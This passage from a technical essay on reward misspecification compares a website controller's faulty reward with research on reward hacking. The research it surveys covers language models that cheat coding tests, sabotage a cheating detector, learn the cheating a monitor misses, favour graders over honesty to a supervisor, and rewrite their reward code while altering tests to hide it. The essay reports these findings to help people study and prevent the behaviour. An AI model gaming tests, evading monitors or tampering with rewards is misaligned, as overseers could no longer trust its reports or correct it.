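Those faults became clear when people watched the agents. Of 67 policies for making a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the supplied reward's target, and all nine looked unnatural, some flailing wildly. To test whether the learning algorithm was to blame, the researchers wrote two simple programs by hand. One made the humanoid hop along facing backwards and the other made it rock in place, and both earned similar rewards. In another task, a simulated care robot scratched a patient's itch and scored well, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

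Only two people rated the behaviour. Both had co-written the paper and knew the purpose of the study, but not which method had produced each clip. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 on whether the robot had completed its task, but at only 0.54 on whether it had done so naturally. There was little doubt about the humanoids, which received the lowest possible score for naturalness in 70 of 73 ratings. The force on the patient's arm was measured, so it does not depend on anyone's opinion.

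Some methods let a model judge videos of the agents when no success score is available. Claude Opus 5's ratings were least accurate for the best policies, where they differed from the benchmark's score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. The human raters' average difference was about 0.23. The judge also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, a problem the human raters noticed. An automated search for a better reward can therefore inherit an error from the success score or the judge, so a developer who suspects the reward should check those too.

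### Which methods suit a live system

Most of these methods train many agents and discard all but the best, which is acceptable only in a simulator. Eureka ran five separate searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 agents, or 400 agents in all. The SWIM agent needed about 20,000 steps to settle. On a live site that made one decision a minute, training one agent would take two weeks and training 400 would take 15 years, and real visitors would experience the failures. At the speed of the SWIM simulator, training 400 agents would take about 26 days on one laptop and much less on several machines.

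ITERS continues training the same agent instead of starting again, but it still used between 300,000 and a million training steps per task. At one step a minute, 300,000 steps would take almost seven months. Inverse reward design and separate rewards need hardly any live experience because a program can do the inference beforehand, but they require a model of the service to predict what each reward would lead to. Comparing trajectories with those of an earlier policy suits a live system in that the operator usually still has the previous version, but it requires retraining the agent after each batch of comparisons.

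Without a simulator, a developer must rely mainly on editing the reward function carefully and testing the edits on recorded trajectories. User complaints can help the developer decide which term to edit, even if nobody trains a network on them.

### Old experience under a new reward

Whichever method produces the new reward, a running agent has already learned from the old one. Many agents store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from each step repeatedly. Every stored step contains the reward the old formula gave it.

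Suppose a developer corrects SWIM's revenue term. On the overloaded site, a step with recommendations on now earns −1.0 instead of 0.2, while a step with them off still earns 0.0. If the buffer mixes old and new steps and a share $f$ of them is old, the average reward with recommendations on is

$$0.2f - 1.0(1-f) = 1.2f - 1$$

The average stays positive as long as more than five sixths of the steps are old. With 50,000 old steps of this kind in the buffer, the agent would have to take another 10,000 bad ones before the average fell to zero.

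The remedy is to recalculate the stored rewards. *PEBBLE* (2021) does this for agents whose reward is learned from human feedback and therefore keeps changing. It relabels all past experience each time the reward changes, which made learning more stable and greatly improved the results. LaRes, one of the methods in BIRD, lets several agents share one buffer and relabels it for each agent's reward. A hand-written reward is even easier to recalculate, provided the system has stored the raw measurements. If SWIM's log records arriving requests but not answered ones, nobody can compute the corrected revenue for past steps.

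Relabelling can't supply experience that the agent never had. If the agent always switched recommendations on at a certain level of traffic, no observed transition supports its value estimate for leaving them off at that level. *MAD-TD* (2024) explains that the agent still uses such estimates to update others. To get the missing experience, the agent has to try leaving recommendations off at that level, either on the live site or in a simulator if there is one.

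When old rewards can't be recalculated, the developer has to decide how much old data to keep. According to *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), discarding old data helps only if removing outdated steps improves learning more than having fewer steps harms it. That paper studies changes in how the environment responds, but the same trade-off applies to rewards. In *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes*, Maity, Modak and Toso (2026) propose deciding separately for each action in each state. Their algorithm starts with data from the current version of the system and adds older versions one at a time, as long as a single average reward is consistent with all the data.

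If at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the rewards and of the transition probabilities changes between versions, the algorithm needs to store only about $1/\epsilon$ versions, which is 20 for $\epsilon = 0.05$. The theory assumes a small table of states and independent samples, and a live website provides neither. A developer who has just edited the reward also knows which term changed, so has less need to detect the change from data. The approach would be more useful if a supplier's prices changed and nobody told the developer.

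The agent's action values are out of date as well, even if every stored reward is correct. In the simplest case, the agent stays in one state and receives the same reward at each step. If each update moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards its target, the error after $k$ updates is

$$e_k = \left(1 - \alpha(1-\gamma)\right)^k e_0$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, it takes 69 updates to halve the error. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it takes 693, so the old reward's effect on the value estimates fades more slowly when the agent gives future rewards more weight. Resetting the value estimates would avoid this delay but would also discard everything the agent had learned about the unchanged terms, and its early experiments after the reset would affect visitors.

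If the system learns separate values for each reward channel, it can adjust immediately when only the weights change. It multiplies the existing values by the new weights and chooses the action with the highest total. If the values are accurate, the resulting policy is at least as good under the new reward as the old policy was, but the agent has to keep learning because the values still assume its old behaviour. A change inside a term, such as the correction to revenue, makes that channel's values wrong from the start, although the values for the other two channels remain a reasonable starting point.

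After a change of reward, developers also cannot compare new values on their usual reward graph with earlier ones. If the corrected formula no longer counts revenue from unanswered requests, the reported reward on an overloaded site drops at once, even though nothing has become worse for visitors. Neither reward is suitable for comparing the old and new policies, since each policy has learned to score well on its own. The developer can instead send a randomly chosen share of visitors to the new policy and compare sales, unanswered requests and returning visitors with those under the old one.

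## Comparison with reward hacking in other settings

Most research on reward hacking concerns video games and language models, but people often apply its lessons to any system that learns from reward. Like a language model that cheats on a coding test, a SWIM agent with a faulty revenue term earns reward for behaviour nobody wanted. Unlike the SWIM agent, however, a language model can detect that a test is grading it. This difference affects which warnings and remedies apply to a small controller.

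### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare a proxy reward, which the agent receives, with a true reward, which represents the intended objective. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

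A proxy reward function is hackable with respect to the true one if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Hackability is a property of a pair of reward functions, so it is closer to misspecification than to hacking.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms earns a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 2.

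A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen looks safer. If the robot always follows a fixed plan, no two plans come out in opposite orders. The safety disappears once the robot can also act at random:

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic and the kitchen | 1 | 2 |
| Clean the attic, and the bedroom half the time | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The proxy ranks the second policy higher and the owner prefers the first.

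Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens almost always. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there:

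$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. Each reward function therefore has one direction of change in these visit counts that raises its return fastest. If the directions differ for the two rewards, some small change of policy goes uphill for one and downhill for the other.

The result still holds when the agent is restricted to policies within a small distance of the best proxy return, or to policies that nearly always choose one particular action in each state (say, at least 95 per cent of the time). It does not hold for a finite set of policies, such as the robot's fixed plans. For any such set, a different reward exists that never reverses the true order, but the theorem does not help a developer find it.

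Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, nearly every hand-written reward is hackable, so knowing that a reward is hackable does not help a developer choose between two of them. They call the definition "arguably too strict". It treats a tiny loss the same as a disastrous one, and it counts policies that an agent would be very unlikely to find. They suggest ignoring reversals below a certain size, or weighting each one by the chance that training leads to it.

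The definition ignores ties, which makes it lenient in one respect. The 2017 utility function for SWIM gave all overloaded configurations the same value, so a pair of overloaded sites, one with ten servers and one with five, would not count as a reversal, even though the tie could lead a program to choose the worse one.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what an operator would notice. It starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* states it, the proxy is hackable if its best policy, $\pi^{*}_{\text{proxy}}$, does worse than the reference:

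$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^{*}_{\text{proxy}}) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

For a live service, the natural reference is the version that ran before. Suppose the old SWIM policy left recommendations off during heavy traffic and earned the owner 1.0 per step, and the new one turns them on and earns 0.9. If sales are what the owner wants, this is reward hacking. If the old policy had been a worse one that earned only 0.8, the new one would not count as reward hacking, even though leaving recommendations off would still be better. The definition therefore covers rewards that make a system worse than it was, but not those that only keep it from doing as well as it could.

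Knox and colleagues object that the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" "implicitly and unfairly blame the agent" for correctly optimising a flawed function. They are plainly right about SWIM, where the reward is the agent's only information about what the owner wants. A team that thinks the agent is cheating may try to restrain it instead of correcting the revenue term. The objection is weaker for a language model that understood a clear request but did something else because it expected a better grade. The developer still made an error in the grading, but the model had other evidence of what the developer wanted.

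### A score from a video game

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and no direct reward for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race, and included the game in a set of tests for racing agents.

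The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

This can happen even when no single target is worth too much. Suppose an agent hits 40 targets in a normal 160-second race, or one every 4 seconds. If it can instead hit three targets every 10 seconds by driving in a loop, it collects them 20 per cent faster, and it can repeat the loop until time runs out. Inspecting the points for each target would not reveal the error, which is that the agent can earn them repeatedly.

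DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. That fits what the agent did, but in OpenAI's account the agent had no separate reward for finishing the race, so there was nothing for the points to shape. Replacing the points with a potential-based bonus would stop the circling, but the agent would then also need a reward for finishing.

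The boat race was easy to deal with because anyone who watched the agent could see the problem and nobody was hurt. OpenAI suggested learning from demonstrations, asking people to rate the agent's attempts, or inferring from many similar games that finishing is usually the point. It also warned that a neural network might infer a high reward for behaviour that serves no sensible goal.

### Reward models learned from people's judgements

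Asking people for ratings became the usual way to train language models for conversation. People see two answers and choose the better one, and a neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. In the most common version, the model gives each answer a score $r$ and predicts that people will prefer $A$ to $B$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

When the scores differ by 1, the predicted probability is 73 per cent. The agent then learns to produce answers with high scores.

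Training a reward model on human ratings removes the need to write a formula, but it introduces two other sources of error. The raters may prefer the wrong thing, and the network may give high scores to answers unlike any they rated. In a 2017 OpenAI example that Skalse and colleagues cite, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, and the reward model wrongly gave this a high score. Such errors are hard to find by inspecting the code, because no line contains them.

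OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* describes a similar failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

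Adding a signal to a reward function can change which answer scores highest, even if the existing signals stay the same. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.6 on the main reward and a flattering one scores 0.5. If users' ratings add 0.2 to the honest answer and 0.4 to the flattering one, the flattering answer now scores higher, at 0.9 to 0.8. Each signal may be a reasonable measure of something, but the developers have changed the balance between them by adding the ratings.

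The new model did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no test for flattery, and it released the update on 25 April. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The trial users were in effect also the source of the ratings, so their approval was poor evidence that the ratings measured the right thing.

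Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable because they never exactly match what people want. They recommend using such a reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then testing the policy before release. OpenAI tested the new version, but the tests missed the property that mattered, which neither the reward nor the list of checks covered.

A language model can also act as the judge. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation on its own, and the auditor learned to exploit both. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model was more robust. They also had to include models with no hidden bad behaviour, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. The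 resulting auditor, based on the small model Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6.

### Language models graded by tests

When a language model writes code, its reward often comes from automated tests. This setting is the most like SWIM, because people usually write the rule and a computer applies it. Tests can be incomplete in the same ways as a formula, and a model can pass them without completing the task.

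*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) examined what else a model learns when it learns to hack its reward. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew were vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to behave badly in tests unrelated to the coding rewards. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases.

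Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversation but not in all of the longer tasks where it acted on its own. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. It still cheated, but its other bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Without that instruction, the model probably learned something general about itself from doing what it knew was forbidden. Because the researchers gave the model information on how to cheat and chose vulnerable tasks, the study does not show how often this happens in normal training.

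Developers can try to detect cheating with a second program, called a monitor, and reduce the reward whenever it flags cheating. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) reports that this fails when the monitor makes systematic errors, because the model stops the cheating that the monitor can detect and learns the kind it misses. Discarding the flagged examples did not prevent the problem either.

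Cloud's alternative, GRAFT, keeps the flagged examples but lets them change only a set of extra parameters. After training, the developer removes these parameters, which removes much or all of the bad behaviour. The monitor never affects the reward, so training does not teach the model to evade it. The method worked in models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, and there was a similar effect when a 32-billion-parameter model learned from a stronger model's examples of cheating.

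### Models that side with their grader

A language model may learn one particular way to cheat without learning why it is rewarded. It may also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and providing it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this reward-seeking. In one of their examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray note in the input mentions a grader that rewards even ones. A model from late in training reasons about the note and answers 4.

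Reward-seeking is hard to measure, because a model that wants to please the grader and one that wants to do the task behave identically when the grader rewards the task. Højmark and colleagues separate the two by changing what the model believes. They make two copies of a model and train each on its own collection of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learns that graders like a certain coding style and that users, or OpenAI's leaders, like the opposite style. The other copy learns the reverse. The researchers then give both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculate

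$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader likes the style}) - \text{rate}(\text{grader dislikes it})$$

where each rate is the share of programs in that style. If one copy uses the style in 80 per cent of programs and the other in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points. Setting the grader against another authority matters, because a model taught only that graders like a style might assume that users like it too.

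Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run that included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training. Gaps between the other authorities stayed small, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) also tests honesty, using a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The paper reports how often the model broke the promise.

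| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version of the model looks more honest than the early one when it expects honesty to be rewarded, and far less honest when it does not. A developer who tested only the first case would conclude that training had improved the model.

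To check the measure, the researchers used models whose tendencies they already knew. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit its rewards had a gap of 86 points in one coding style, compared with 33 for the original. A second such model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which matched its trainers' impression. Because the original gpt-oss-120b already had a gap above zero, the size of a gap means more when compared with another model's than by itself.

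Training on automatically checked tasks may not increase reward-seeking in every model. In a December 2026 blog post, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this training, and did not find the effect. This is one negative result on a different model, so it does not refute the finding for o3.

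One possible reason for such differences is the variety of the training tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computing favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. As a rough illustration, if 1,000 rewarded attempts are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind is reinforced at most 100 times, while a habit of working out what the grader wants can be reinforced all 1,000 times. With 100 kinds of task, the trick is reinforced at most ten times. *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion using a separate toy model, in which reward-seeking wins out if the tasks are varied enough, even if it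 is very rare at the start.

### Learners that interfere with their own reward

In all the cases so far, the program that computed the reward worked as written. An agent may also alter a sensor, the memory that stores the reward or the code that calculates it, which researchers call reward tampering. Skalse and colleagues treat this as a special case of reward hacking, but they consider the boundary imprecise because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if the state recorded its effects.

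In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks whose rewards it could exploit, at first by flattery and later by altering a checklist. They then gave it a task in which it could reach the code that calculated its reward. It changed that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14 per cent, though it had never practised doing so. In seven of the 45, it also altered tests in a way that hid the change. A model without this training never changed the code in 100,000 attempts.

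These rates are low, and the researchers designed the series of tasks to encourage this progression. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* shows that the behavior can spread from mild cases to severe ones, not that it usually will. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* later reported that language models trained in four deliberately flawed environments, including one that allowed tampering, often learned to exploit the flaws without being instructed to.

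A learner does not need to tamper with its reward if its developers let it choose that reward. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, asked a small language model to rate each of its answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and used the number as the reward. The 60 runs started from the same model and used the same questions, but the resulting models behaved very differently. Some claimed to have feelings, one produced strings of hyphenated words, and one declared its own answers complete and worthy of full marks. Although this was a toy project, it shows that such a reward does little to constrain behaviour.

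### How the settings differ

The table compares these cases with SWIM.

| Setting | Who writes the reward | Can the learner represent the grader? | What developers can inspect | How the error comes to light | How quickly they can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIM | The developers | No | Formula, measurements, action values | Sales, complaints, odd decisions | Minutes to edit, then thousands of steps to relearn |
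| Game score | The game's makers | No | Scoring rules, recordings of play | Someone watches the agent | One new training run |
| Learned reward model | Raters, through a neural network | Yes, if the learner is a language model | Ratings and scores, but no formula | Users or expert testers | About a day to restore GPT-4o's old version, longer to fix the reward |
| Language model graded by tests | Whoever writes the tests | Yes | Tests, transcripts, written reasoning | Monitors, or people who read transcripts | Quick for a test, slower for habits already learned |
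| Learner that can alter its reward | The developers, until the learner intervenes | Yes, in the language-model studies | Code and a record of changes to it | A separate copy of the reward disagrees | Quick to restore the code, but training on false rewards has to be undone |

People can read a hand-written reward function and still misjudge what it will lead to. This happened with CoastRunners, whose rules OpenAI's researchers could have read, and with SWIM, whose revenue formula is a single line. With a learned reward model, developers cannot calculate by hand why one answer scores higher than another, so they depend more on comparing examples.

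Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which provides evidence that other learners don't. Højmark and colleagues consider this a poor way to measure reward-seeking. A model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down, and what it writes often does not match what it does. In SWIM, by contrast, the agent uses its action values to choose what to do, though these values don't measure intentions.

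The speed of correction depends mainly on what the developers kept. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o because it still had that version. The operator of a continuously learning system has to save copies of the policy deliberately, and a saved copy may no longer suit current traffic. GRAFT allows a different kind of fast correction by keeping unwanted learning in parameters that the developer can delete. Similarly, SWIM has separate reward channels, so the developer can immediately set the weight of a suspect channel to zero.

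### Lessons for a controller with five actions

The boat race is the most useful of these cases for a SWIM developer. The agent's loop did not require knowledge of the score or its author, and a small controller can fall into the same kind of loop. Such loops are also much easier to search for in SWIM. Its five actions give 625 possible sequences of four, and a simulator can run them all from the same starting state, whereas a language model that chooses from 100,000 word fragments has 10 billion possible sequences of two. If a sequence returns the site to its original configuration, earns more reward than doing nothing would have, and leaves the site no better off, the developer has probably found a loophole.

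The lesson of the GPT-4o case also applies to SWIM. If a developer adds a fourth channel for returning visitors, the old weights no longer produce the same balance, even though nobody has changed them. The developer should then repeat the comparisons that justified those weights. A trial on a few users will not show whether the weights are still right if it measures success by the same signal used in the reward.

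Cloud's result about monitors applies to any learner, because it does not depend on the learner wanting to hide anything. Suppose the SWIM agent earns an extra 0.2 per step by leaving recommendations on during an overload, and a monitor subtracts 1 whenever it detects this. If the monitor misses half the cases at random, the average penalty of 0.5 exceeds the gain, and the agent learns to stop. If the missed half are instead all the cases at night, the agent stops only by day, provided it can tell day from night. A developer who adds penalties in response to complaints should therefore check when people complain. There may be too few visitors at three in the morning for anyone to report a slow site, so the agent could keep leaving recommendations on at that hour without being penalized.

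Skalse and colleagues advise testing a policy before releasing it, which is harder when the system learns during operation. A company that releases a retrained version every few hours, as Cursor does, can test each version first, but an agent that updates itself on the live site has changed again by the time a test finishes. Its developer can limit how much the policy changes between tests, or let a copy learn from the live data while the tested version makes the decisions. Using a copy makes the system somewhat slower to adapt, and fast adaptation was the reason for learning during operation.

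The SWIM agent cannot tamper in the strict sense, because none of its five actions can alter the monitoring code. It can still affect what the monitor measures. If the software records a missing latency as zero, an agent that overloads the site until no request gets an answer receives the highest satisfaction score. The result is the same as if the agent had broken the sensor. The safeguard in both cases is a second measurement that the agent's reward does not use.

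Other findings about language models have no counterpart in SWIM. The agent's state consists of quantities such as traffic and response time, so it has no beliefs about a grader that invented documents could change, and nobody can tell it that a loophole is acceptable. A wrong revenue term will not teach it to sabotage its developers' tools, because it has no concept of a developer and no actions that could affect those tools. People worry about reward-seeking mostly because a model might behave well only while it thinks someone is grading it. The SWIM agent behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching, so developers can see its actual behavior in the log.

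More varied training tasks may make a language model more likely to pursue reward for its own sake. Running the SWIM agent through quiet nights, sudden surges and server failures doesn't carry this risk, and it is one of the better ways to reveal a wrong reward. In the Hungry Thirsty task, for example, P23's reward looked correct until someone moved the food further from the water.
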